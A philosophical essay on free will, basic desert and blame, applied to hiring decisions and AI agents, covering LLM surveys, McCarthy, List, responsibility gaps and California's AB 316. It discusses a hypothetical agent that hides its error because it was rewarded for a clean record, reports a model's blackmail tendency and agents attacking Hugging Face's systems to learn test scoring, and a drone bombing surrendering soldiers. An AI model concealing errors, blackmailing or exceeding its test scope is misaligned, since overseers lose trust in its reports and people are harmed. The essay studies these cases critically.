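A poll of philosophers is weak evidence about free will. Only 23 per cent of the 7,685 philosophers invited completed Bourget and Chalmers's survey. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were overrepresented and women were underrepresented. Outside six mainly English-speaking countries, the survey covered only philosophers who publish in English. Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that the results are a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophy tends to converge on it. Philosophers also read the same arguments and teach one another,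 so the opinions of compatibilists are far from independent of each other.

The survey also measured belief in free will, but Ana needs a figure for belief in basic desert, and some compatibilists accept the first without the second. Suppose that all the libertarians in the survey believe in basic desert and that the only others who might are compatibilists. The total is then 78 per cent if all the compatibilists believe in it and 39 per cent if a third of them do. A program that took its credence from the survey would therefore approve or reject the suspension depending on whether more than about 36 per cent of compatibilists believe in basic desert, which the survey didn't measure.

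### What language models answer

A builder could ask the model what it thinks about free will instead of consulting philosophers. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports a survey of 42 questions given to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In one question about human behaviour, the models had to choose between "free will is real, at least for some behaviors" and the claim that all behaviour is determined. Compatibilists, the largest group of philosophers, can accept both, so the question has no proper answer for them.

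Each model took the survey ten times. A model's answers differed between two runs on 13 per cent of the questions on average, ranging from 5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 21 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Those figures cover the whole survey, which also asked about God, sex and the purpose of life.

In *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, Balani and Panda (2026) tested free will separately by asking Gemini the question 30 times, each in a new conversation. They had a model reduce each answer to a stance and a brief reason, then measured how much these differed in meaning, with 0 meaning no difference.

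| Question | Variation in Gemini's answers |
|---|---|
| Prove that the square root of 2 is irrational | 0.064 |
| Does free will exist? | 0.181 |
| Is this piece of code correct? | 0.187 |
| Four questions about the model's own experience (average) | 0.343 |

Gemini's answers about free will varied no more than its answers about the code, which were right every time. But this measure of variation can't reliably distinguish a change in position from a change in wording, and Balani and Panda tested only one family of models.

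The models' answers are less stable when other text comes before the question. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the models a 171-word prompt about mindfulness, emptiness, the unity of all things and boundless care, they became more likely to choose determinism. This was one of the prompt's largest effects. The models also moved towards determinism after long conversations between two copies of the same model, although this part of the survey used only one such conversation per model.

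If Ana has spent the evening discussing meditation with an assistant, it may be more likely to tell her that her choice was determined than to tell her manager the same thing the next morning. A model that always gave the same answer could still be wrong. In the first row of the suspension table, a fall in the program's credence from 0.45 to 0.35 would be enough to reverse its recommendation.

### How sure is sure enough?

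The philosophers Ben Vilhauer, Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso think that betting on desert is the wrong approach even if the credence is accurate. Their argument borrows the standard of proof from criminal law:

1. Punishing someone because she deserves it means harming her deliberately.
2. It is wrong to harm someone seriously and deliberately unless the justification is sound beyond reasonable doubt.
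3. This justification is sound only if she has the kind of free will that basic desert requires.
4. Nobody has shown beyond reasonable doubt that anyone has it.
5. So it is wrong to punish people on this ground.

The argument doesn't require free will to be an illusion. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that people deserve punishment could accept it, just as a juror who is 80 per cent sure that a defendant is guilty should vote to acquit.

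A related argument is about individual cases rather than free will in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions sceptics such as Gideon Rosen, who hold that in any particular case we lack good enough evidence that someone is responsible in this sense. Rosen argues that blame depends on whether the wrongdoer knew better, which is hard to establish. Ana may have hidden her error while thinking she ought to report it, or she may have convinced herself that silence was fine. A program with access to all her emails might not be able to tell which.

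A machine can build the standard of proof into the sum. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we use his ratio and count each point of undeserved suffering ten times, the suspension is worth 3 − 50, or −47, when Ana doesn't deserve it and still 3 when she does, so p has to be above 0.94.

But applying the same multiplier would rule out the review too, because Ana's 1-point loss would count as 10 against a benefit of 2.5. Sceptics therefore have to explain why the strict standard applies to punishment and not to the protective measures they favour, including quarantining dangerous criminals. They answer that protection relies on the right of self-defence, which hardly anyone doubts. That is convincing when the measure is having a colleague check Ana's work, but less so when the state detains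 someone for decades, because people disagree about how far self-defence can justify that.

Another objection is that courts ask for proof of the facts, not of philosophy. In the same survey, 5.4 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards scepticism about the external world, and no judge acquits a defendant on that ground. Sceptics about free will have a good answer to this. If there were no external world, there would be no prisoner to harm, but a prisoner suffers just as much if there is no free will.

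### Does withholding blame wrong anyone?

The standard-of-proof argument assumes that leniency is the safe choice. Retributivists can reply that withholding deserved blame is also wrong. If Ana deserves to suffer for what she did and the firm does nothing to her, the firm treats Ben's dismissal as bad luck. Those who share Herbert Morris's view would add that the firm also wrongs Ana by not treating her as someone whose choices count.

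Suppose that sparing Ana a suspension she deserves would wrong Ben by 2.5 points. Without the tenfold multiplier, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.27, as it did when her suffering counted as a positive good at half weight, but with the multiplier it falls only from 0.94 to 0.90. The wrong to Ben would have to be worth 67.5 points to bring the threshold back to 0.4. So the reply works only if failing to punish is nearly as grave as punishing unjustly, and criminal courts have long assumed that it isn't. They acquit people who are probably guilty, knowing that this will wrong some of the victims.

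Sceptics can also say that most of what Ben is owed, such as an apology and the offer of his job back, doesn't require Ana to suffer. If he gets all that and still wants her to suffer, he may feel cheated when she doesn't. Whether he really has been cheated depends on whether basic desert exists, so his feeling can't settle the question.

The retributivist's reply is stronger when the blame is mild. The argument for a strict standard concerns serious harm, and it would be absurd for Ben to need proof beyond reasonable doubt before being cold to Ana in the corridor. A prison sentence clearly needs the strict standard. An unpaid suspension is in between, and a firm that uses a program to decide suspensions should say which standard it has chosen.

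### Three ways to build the machine

A designer who accepts that the question is open has roughly three policies to choose from. Under each, the program would give Ana's manager a different answer.

| Policy | What the program might tell the manager |
|---|---|
| Adopt one theory, such as a compatibilism that includes basic desert | Ana deserves to be suspended. |
| Use only judgements common to all the theories | Ana knowingly put Ben at risk. She should explain herself and apologise, and someone should check her work. |
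| Present the disagreement and leave the verdict to people | The suspension does more good than harm only if Ana's suffering counts for less than 0.6 of anyone else's. Philosophers disagree about whether it does. |

Adopting one theory of free will makes a program consistent, and people who dislike the theory at least know what to object to. But choosing a theory is difficult. Compatibilism is the most popular, but its supporters disagree about basic desert, the issue that matters here.

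A designer who left the choice of theory to a debate between machines would still be making it himself when he wrote the judge's instructions. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes debates about whether free will exists between two copies of OpenAI's o4-mini, one arguing as an empiricist and the other as a believer in the supernatural. A third copy judged each exchange, with ten debates under each of three standards. The empiricist did better when the judge scored logic, either alone or together with an ethics of duty, because the supernaturalist's claims couldn't be tested. When the judge scored only the ethics, the supernaturalist did better with similar arguments.

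The second policy, relying only on judgements the theories share, lets the manager use most judgements about Ana, because most don't depend on basic desert. It also supports the review, which does more good than harm whether her suffering counts fully or not at all. But it shows only that the review is better than doing nothing, since someone who gives her suffering no weight will still prefer the suspension.

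This policy isn't neutral either. A program that never counts desert will make the same recommendations as one designed by a free will sceptic, and a retributivist could fairly complain about that. The standard-of-proof argument is a reason to accept the bias when the harm would be serious, but a much weaker one when the manager only wants to know whether to reprimand Ana.

A machine that presents the disagreement about free will leaves the decision to a person who can be held accountable for it. But that person may pick the theory that supports what they already wanted to do, and the policy is useless if a program handles thousands of cases that nobody reads.

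It can also turn into evasion. The philosophers interviewed for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024) complained that models avoided questions, gave users the answers they wanted and changed those answers too easily. When an interviewee pointed out a problem, the model would produce a plausible correction that didn't fix it. Those models are old, but a current one could still list four theories of free will without explaining to the manager what difference they make to Ana.

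The second and third policies work well together. The program can state the common judgements as its own and recommend the review, since the case for a review doesn't depend on desert. If the manager asks whether Ana also deserves to suffer, the program can tell him that philosophers disagree and show him how much the suspension depends on the answer. It should not decide on its own to give her suffering less weight. If he still wants to suspend her, he will have to give the reason himself.

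## Could a machine have free will, and could it deserve blame?

Suppose the firm had given Ana's part of the project to an AI agent, a program that works towards a goal over many steps with little supervision. The agent makes the same error and estimates the risk to Ben just as Ana did. Its training rewarded it for a clean record, so it does not report the error, and Ben loses his job.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula for blame can be applied to a machine unchanged. Ana's blame was reduced from 0.25 to 0.175 because she would have lost 3 points by reporting. A machine with no well-being to lose would get the full 0.25. This makes the machine more blameworthy than Ana, which most people would find odd. But applying the formula to a machine already assumes that it can deserve blame.

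### "I can, but I won't"

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought useful robots would need something like human free will and that engineers would have to design it. The motto of *Free Will – Even for Robots* (McCarthy, 2000) comes from his daughter Sarah, who told him at age four, "I can, but I won't." He thought a fairly simple program could represent that thought about itself and act on it, even if it was completely deterministic.

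McCarthy's account has an external and an introspective side. The external side is the set of results that a program can achieve:

Poss(P, s) = {x | Can(P, x, s)}

Here P is the program, s is its situation, and the set contains every result x that P can bring about in s. The introspective side is what the program knows about this set.

"Can" needs a definition that works for a machine whose every step follows from the one before. McCarthy's method is to disconnect one part of a system and replace its output signals with signals chosen by hand. The part can bring about a result if some sequence of these signals would produce it.

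In his example, three parts of a machine update together at each tick of a clock. Part 2 keeps a running total, which starts at 0 and never falls. Part 1 sends it a 2 at the first tick, so the total jumps to 2 and is never 1. If we unplugged part 1 and sent part 2 a 1 instead, the total would be 1. So part 1 can make the total 1, but won't. Part 3 can't make the total 1, because the 2 from part 1 takes it past 1 whatever part 3 sends.

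This is much the same as deleting Ana's equation from a structural causal model and setting her action to "report". The AI agent could have reported its error by this test, because a message sent in its place would have reached the team.

What a man can do depends on where we imagine disconnecting him. If we disconnect him at his joints and move them by hand, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would get him over it. If we disconnect him at the nerves that drive his muscles, he can't jump that high, but he can ride a unicycle without ever having learned. McCarthy also imagined an "organ of will" that makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain. If we disconnect the man there, he can't ring the president's private number, because he doesn't know it.

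McCarthy thought each of these meanings of "can" was useful for something. If we kept narrowing the meaning, we would reach one in which a person can do only what he actually does, which McCarthy considered superfluous. An incompatibilist would say this last meaning is the one that matters for blame. McCarthy didn't address that dispute because he set aside questions of credit and blame.

He prefers a wider meaning for a practical reason. A program that decides by reasoning hasn't yet worked out what it will do, so it has to treat everything its outputs could achieve as possible. It would also benefit from knowing about its options as a whole. The chess programs McCarthy described score one move after another, whereas a human player notices that her position is cramped and tries to get more room. A robot that could assess its options this way could conclude that it had too few and arrange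 to have more next time.

McCarthy's sense of freedom also matters outside engineering. He pointed out that East Germany denied its citizens choices, not whatever freedom quantum mechanics might provide.

### List's three conditions

The philosopher Christian List holds that free will requires more than a set of achievable results. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) proposes three conditions that he thinks are together necessary and sufficient for free will in both people and machines.

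| Condition | What it requires | What would show it in the agent that hid the error |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional agency | The system pursues goals, guided by states that work like beliefs and desires | Its estimate of Ben's risk and its goal of a clean record help to explain its silence |
| Alternative possibilities | The system has different courses of action open to it | The best explanation describes it as choosing between reporting and keeping quiet |
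| Causal control | The system's beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does | Without the goal it would have reported, and with the goal it would also keep quiet in similar circumstances |

List adapts his method from Daniel Dennett, who held that a thing is an intentional agent if we can usefully predict it by treating it as one. This makes agency seem to depend on the observer. List instead treats a successful explanation of a system as an agent as evidence that it really is one, much as physicists treat the success of theories of gravity as evidence for gravity.

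Agency is the condition that critics of language models are most likely to dispute. A model may answer the same question differently when users rephrase it, which suggests that it matches patterns in text and has no beliefs. List replies with an argument from Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that an accurate picture of the world helps a system predict text, so training may produce something like beliefs as a by-product. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that language models contain representations of places and dates, and that these representations held up under different prompts. This is some evidence of beliefs, but little evidence about whether the models have stable goals.

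For causal control, List asks whether we can change what a system does by changing its goals and representations, or only by changing low-level details. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to partly meet this condition. Strengthening its "desperate" vector made blackmail more likely, although Anthropic's researchers produced that state artificially.

### A choice for a deterministic program

Alternative possibilities are harder to find in a computer, because its detailed state at one moment usually determines its state at the next. List answers that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system.

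Suppose a million detailed states of the agent's hardware and inputs all fit the description "wants a clean record, wants to be honest and puts Ben's risk at 0.30". The agent keeps quiet in 700,000 of them and reports in the other 300,000. Someone who describes the agent by its goals and beliefs has to say that it could do either, even though someone who knows its exact state can say which it will do. List thinks the description by goals and beliefs is the relevant one, because choices exist only at the level of agents, not at the level of neurons.

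An incompatibilist will object that the agent was in only one of the million states, and in that state it could only keep quiet. On this view, the other states show what similar agents might do. McCarthy made a weaker claim about the same kind of situation. In his example, a chess player may be unable to tell which of two moves a program will make, while superhuman Martians could work it out from the electronics. He called the player's view an approximation to a deterministic program. List, by contrast, thinks the higher-level possibilities are real. Whether he is right depends largely on what "could have done otherwise" means, which philosophers have long disputed.

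List would attribute free will to a system only when treating it as a choosing agent explains it clearly better than not doing so. This test is stricter in one respect than that of McCarthy, who attributed a little free will to chess programs because they consider alternatives. A simple chess program fails List's test because we can explain it just as well by describing it as a rule that turns one position into the next, and a thermostat fails for the same reason.

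This could make free will depend on how clever the observers are, so that our agent would lose its free will if engineers learned to explain it completely from its circuits. List can deny this, because he treats an explanation in terms of goals as evidence of free will, not as what free will consists in. A person wouldn't stop having goals because someone had a low-level account of their brain either. Still, the more engineers could explain without mentioning goals, the weaker the evidence would become.

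List also thinks it doesn't matter that many systems do nothing until someone gives them an instruction. An agent that is idle between tasks is like a hibernating animal, and it may exercise free will while it is working.

### Minecraft and a killer drone

Unlike List, the Finnish philosopher Frank Martela claims that some current systems have free will. In 2025 he applied List's conditions to agents that combine a language model with memory and planning. Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* describes his two examples. One is Voyager, which plays the computer game Minecraft by setting itself goals, breaking them into plans and adjusting its tactics when they fail. The other is Spitenik, a fictitious assassin drone with the abilities of current unmanned aircraft.

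Martela argues that the only workable way to explain what either of them does is to say that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He concludes that both have "functional free will", which doesn't require consciousness or "physical free will", in which intentions would alter physical chains of cause and effect. List agrees with most of this but rejects the distinction because it suggests that functional free will is inferior. He thinks free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical sort to compare it with.

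Martela's case is stronger for Voyager than for a program that answers one question and stops, because Voyager's goals explain a long series of different actions. But his conclusion rests on an argument about the best explanation, not on an experimental finding. Someone who thinks free will requires control over where one's goals came from can accept his explanation of Voyager's behavior and still deny that it has free will.

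In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela says that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the agent, though he adds that free will is not sufficient for moral responsibility. "Move" is misleading, because one party's responsibility needn't reduce another's, as Chockler and Halpern's election example showed. A developer who trained an agent to value a clean record above everything else would be no less responsible if the agent had free will.

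### Made to be selfish

In Pereboom's thought experiment, neuroscientists program Professor Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, and he later commits a murder. Pereboom meant this as a far-fetched analogy for an ordinary person in a deterministic world, but it describes a machine almost literally. Developers chose the rewards that made our agent put its record before Ben's job. If Plum doesn't deserve blame for the murder, the agent hardly deserves it for hiding an error, even if it meets all of List's conditions.

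List answers that nobody controls everything that shaped them. Judges don't ask whether a defendant chose his own character, and if free will required that, no human would have it. The philosopher Kendy Hess argues that a company can act on its own reasons, even if it looks like a puppet of the people who set it up and run it, and List thinks the same may be true of AI systems.

A compatibilist might add that developers seldom choose an agent's goals as precisely as Pereboom's neuroscientists chose Plum's. Developers reward some behaviour, and the agent may learn something they didn't intend. In our case, they might have wanted the agent to make fewer errors but trained it to report fewer. This makes training look more like an upbringing than like manipulation. But a goal the developers gave the agent by accident is no more its own doing than one they gave it on purpose.

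So the objection works well against basic desert, for machines as well as people. It does little against free will in List's sense, since a designed agent may still respond to reasons and choose between options. It also raises a practical question that Pereboom's ordinary deterministic man doesn't, which is whether to blame whoever shaped the agent. If the neuroscientists made Plum kill, we can blame them, and if a company deliberately trained an agent to conceal errors, we can blame the company. Blame is harder to assign when nobody intended what the agent learned.

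### Goals of its own, and feelings about them

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List by researchers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, presses the point about goals further. It draws on Robert Kane's view that a free person must be the ultimate source of her own ends. A driverless car can find a clever new route, but it can't decide that getting there doesn't matter. The critique distinguishes three levels:

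1. Functional autonomy, which is the flexible pursuit of fixed goals without constant human direction.
2. Strong free will, which adds the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in the light of values.
3. Moral responsibility, which adds sensitivity to norms and an ability to reflect on reasons.

The critique places all current AI systems on the first level and says that List mistakes that level for free will.

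We can reasonably require a morally responsible agent to be able to revise its goals. Ana, for example, could come to care less about her standing and more about Ben. But by Galen Strawson's argument, revising her goals wouldn't make her their ultimate source. If responsibility requires being the ultimate source of one's goals, people fail the requirement along with machines. If it requires only the ability to reconsider them, a machine might qualify one day. Developers have a good reason not to hurry to build such a machine, because an agent that can discard its ultimate goals can discard the ones that keep it safe.

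According to the critique, revising goals requires consciousness, because nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing. It cites research by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues in which people's willingness to ascribe free will was linked to emotions such as guilt, pride and regret. Most people would therefore not consider a machine free if it could feel neither guilt nor pride.

List treats free will and consciousness as separate questions. Outsiders can investigate whether something makes choices, whereas consciousness is about what things are like from the inside. He thinks a being could in principle choose and control its actions without experiencing anything, or have experiences without controlling anything. The surveys don't refute him, because they show what people associate with free will, not what it requires.

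Some of the critique's other objections don't apply to List's view. One is that he treats high-level descriptions as convenient summaries with no causal role, but his third condition is that goals and beliefs make a difference to actions. Another is that he confuses autonomy with the free will that makes someone responsible. List explicitly says that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which also requires moral cognition, the ability to think in moral terms. Great apes probably have free will by his standard, but he doesn't suggest that they are morally responsible.

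Consciousness matters much more for desert. Suspending Ana without pay was worth 3 − 5w, where w was the weight of her suffering, and the retributivist and the sceptic disagreed about w. Suppose suspending the agent would also spare other people 3 points. If the agent can't suffer, the suspension is worth 3 whatever w is, so the retributivist and the sceptic would agree on its value. But the retributivist couldn't call it punishment, because the agent would lose nothing that matters to it. Whether current models feel anything is unsettled, and if a machine could suffer, the disagreement about w would return.

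### The responsibility gap

If the agent can't deserve blame, we naturally look for a person who does. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes there won't be one. People are normally to blame only for what they could control. A driver whose wheel comes off isn't at fault if she had the car checked and couldn't have foreseen the failure. The makers and users of a machine that keeps learning may likewise be unable to predict or control what it does. Matthias called this lack of anyone to blame a responsibility gap.

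Robert Sparrow gave the best-known example in 2007. An autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that bombing them would frighten the other side. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges.

Sparrow considered three candidates for blame. The programmers built a machine to make its own decisions, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer couldn't control the decision either. That leaves the machine, but Sparrow thought that being responsible requires being punishable, and a machine can't suffer. He concluded that armies must not use such weapons, because a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for the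 deaths.

Several philosophers deny that the gap exists. Sven Nyholm, for example, argues that such machines act as junior partners to the people who start, supervise and manage them, so those people remain responsible. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that gaps may occur but think the benefits of a technology can outweigh them. The case for a gap is weakest when somebody could have foreseen the general kind of harm. Our agent's developers may not have predicted that it would endanger Ben, but they could have foreseen that rewarding a clean record would encourage concealment.

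Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci point out that even when someone is to blame, nobody may be able to explain what a system did, a public agency may be unable to give citizens reasons for its decisions, and engineers may not realise what they have a duty to prevent.

### Someone to punish

John Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, was less interested in whether anyone is responsible than in what people will want. His argument runs roughly as follows:

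1. When something causes a serious wrong, people want to punish it, or someone responsible for it, in proportion to what they think is deserved.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more harm.
3. People will therefore want to punish robots or the people behind them.
4. Often neither the robots nor those people will deserve it.
5. So people will want retribution and find no suitable person to direct it at.

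Danaher calls this a retribution gap and distinguishes it from a gap in compensation. A victim who sues for negligence usually has to show that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm, which is difficult if the machine learned its behaviour after leaving the factory. But a legislature can solve that by making manufacturers pay regardless of fault or setting up an insurance fund. Ben could get his lost wages that way, but he would still have no one to blame.

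The fourth step matters most. Danaher doubts that robots have the mental states that culpability requires. Their makers may have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it, and in a large team each person's share of the blame may be tiny compared with the damage. We don't treat the makers of other useful devices as grossly negligent just for releasing them, which is a reason not to treat the makers of autonomous machines that way.

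Danaher considers two ways of filling the gap. One is to punish the machine, as Basil Fawlty does in the comedy *Fawlty Towers* when he thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Danaher objects that this would satisfy the urge to punish by deceiving people about who deserves what. It would also tempt companies to build robots that attract blame and so protect their makers. In an experiment by Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds, people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, and less when it explained what it was doing. A company might therefore shift blame onto its robot by giving it more autonomy and having it explain less.

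The other way is to borrow a rule from armies, where commanders answer for their troops. Senior managers would accept responsibility in advance for whatever their robots did, which would give them fair warning and a strong reason to be careful. Danaher thinks this might work, though he warns that such rules can clash with people's intuitions. A retributivist would also have to ask whether a manager who took every precaution deserves to suffer.

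Danaher warns that if the retribution gap stays open, people may punish scapegoats or lose faith in courts that keep finding nobody guilty. He also thinks the gap gives opponents of retribution an opportunity. A free will sceptic would welcome it, since he thinks that every crime has a retribution gap and that nobody deserves to suffer for Ana's silence either.

### Whom people blame

Sparrow assumed that people would be unwilling to hold a robot morally responsible. Kneer and Christen tested this in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2023), using a version of his story. In it, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. About half the participants read that the pilot was an experienced man called Woods, and the others read that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

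The researchers recruited 398 people and kept 307 after checks on attention, reading time and native language. Of those 307, 103 were in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. Participants rated how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were, on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the difference between the robot and human versions in standard deviations.

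| Rating | All | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the bombing | 0.14 (not significant) | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Pilot's moral responsibility, lower for the robot | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| General's moral responsibility, higher with the robot | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Average for pilot and general | 0.16 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.22 (not significant) | 0.33 (not significant) |

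People held the robot less responsible than the man, but they still considered it partly responsible. Its average rating was above the middle of the scale overall, in the United States and in Germany, and close to the middle in Japan. They held the general more responsible when he had sent a robot, so the total responsibility they assigned was about the same whether or not a machine was involved.

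Kneer and Christen conclude that people partly excuse humans who work with autonomous systems. The figures in a draft of their study support this only in a limited sense. People assigned less responsibility to the general who sent the robot than to a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself, but more than to a general who sent a human pilot, which is the fairer comparison. On this evidence, a commander who hopes to avoid blame by using a machine would be making a mistake. However, Kneer and Christen also cite a study by Till Feier and colleagues in which people escaped more punishment by delegating to machines than to other people.

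The results fit Danaher's prediction that people will look for someone to hold responsible. They don't directly test the desire for retribution, because the researchers asked about responsibility, not punishment. Someone can rate a robot 5 out of 7 for moral responsibility without wanting it to suffer. The study also used only one story, about a war crime, in three rich countries.

In some other experiments, people blame machines as much as humans or more. In others, including studies by Daniel Shank and Alyssa DeSanti based on real incidents, they judge machines less harshly. Researchers don't yet know why people blame machines at all. People may think the machines have bad intentions, or they may just be using a habit of speech that works well for talking about humans.

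### Should anyone satisfy the urge?

Danaher's first step describes what people want, and he notes that many legal philosophers think they are right to want it. Kraaijeveld (2020), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, accepts that people have retributive intuitions but argues that these can't justify punishing anyone when a robot has done harm and there is no clear candidate for blame.

Debunking arguments of this kind explain where a belief comes from to show that holding it isn't good evidence that it's true. Groups that punished cheats probably cooperated better than groups that didn't, so evolution may have given people a strong urge to punish. They would have this urge whether or not anyone deserved to suffer, so the feeling that punishment is right would be weak evidence that it is.

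Kraaijeveld compares the urge to an unconscious prejudice. People may not be able to help having it, but they can notice it and try not to act on it. For Ben, that would mean recognising that his wish to see somebody suffer isn't a reason to blame whichever engineer is closest at hand.

The argument removes one justification for retribution, but it doesn't show that nobody deserves punishment. The same reasoning may also discredit people's sympathy for victims, which evolution presumably shaped too. Nor does it close Danaher's gap, because people would still want retribution. But if that urge isn't evidence that anyone deserves punishment, government officials have no reason to find someone to punish to satisfy it, though they may still have to deal with angry people.

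### The point of blaming a machine

Ben might blame the agent without thinking that it deserves anything. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, distinguish whether a machine is blameworthy from whether blaming it makes sense. They think blaming a machine makes sense if doing so achieves enough of the useful things that blame achieves among people. They consider only systems that have goals and some representation of the world, and act on both.

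Blaming a machine can't serve as retribution, because blame can't hurt a machine that feels nothing, and Altehenger and Menges don't think retribution is valuable anyway. But blame might change the machine's behaviour. Engineers could collect people's complaints and adjust the system, or the system could learn from the complaints directly. It might even learn more reliably than a person, because it won't give in to temptation once it has learned, and it needn't respond to criticism by blaming somebody else.

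This is too optimistic about what a machine would learn. Our agent hid its error because its training rewarded a clean record. People blame an agent only for the errors they discover, so learning to avoid blame would give it another reason to hide them. To prevent this, its trainers would have to reward it for admitting its errors.

Blame can also start a conversation about what went wrong. Altehenger and Menges doubted that the systems of 2024 could take part, because a language model couldn't explain how it had reached a decision. Current assistants readily offer explanations, but these may not be the true ones. People can still discuss the machine's conduct among themselves, as they do the wrongs of long-dead slaveholders.

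Protest and signalling don't require the machine to understand anything either. If a driverless car puts its passengers' speed ahead of pedestrians' safety, a pedestrian who protests stands up for himself and shows others what he cares about. Blame can also change a relationship. Ben could stop relying on the agent or refuse to work with it, whether or not it noticed.

Altehenger and Menges claim only that these benefits give us some reason to blame machines, which other reasons may outweigh. One such reason is that most of the benefits would be just as great if the pedestrian blamed the car's manufacturer. He would still protest and show what he stands for, and the manufacturer can apologise, compensate him and change the car. If he habitually blames the car instead, the manufacturer may escape blame.

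The philosopher Dane Gogoshin goes further than Altehenger and Menges. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021), she argues that people hold robots to a higher standard than their own practices require. Ordinary praise and blame mostly teach people to follow moral rules, although philosophers say that responsible agents need consciousness or empathy. A robot that reliably followed those rules could be responsible enough to belong to the moral community. Where it fell short, other forms of accountability could compensate, and Gogoshin would apply them to people with the same shortcomings.

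Her view suits forward-looking blame but doesn't support basic desert, and it would poorly describe how Ben feels. He probably wants Ana to care that he lost his job, not just to obey a rule.

### Who answers in practice

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) concluded that its AI agents had probably carried out the July 2026 attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' abilities. The testing organisation METR also investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It said their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

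METR's explanation is the kind List has in mind, because it refers to what the agents were trying to achieve. About 500 agents didn't take part, so systems of the same general kind did different things in the same test. That fits List's idea of alternative possibilities, although the agents may not all have had the same information.

None of this led people to hold the agents accountable. OpenAI moved to contain them and, according to Axios, later paused part of its training for two weeks. Those measures look like quarantine rather than punishment. In September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI.

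The law takes a similar position. Intent matters in many areas of law, and *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) discusses its role in deciding whether an agreement has legal effect, how culpable an offender is and which risks people have a duty to foresee. A company might try to avoid liability by saying that its machine formed its own intention. California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, rules out one version of this defence in civil cases. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously.

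The statute applies whether or not the system has free will. A court could accept everything Martela says about an agent and still refuse to let its owner avoid liability by blaming the agent. But the statute doesn't make the owner automatically liable. Defendants may still dispute that the system caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or say that someone else was partly at fault.

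If Ben sued his firm in California, the firm couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had decided on its own to keep quiet. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the concealment, but Ben's lawyer would ask what the firm expected when it used an agent whose training had rewarded a clean record.
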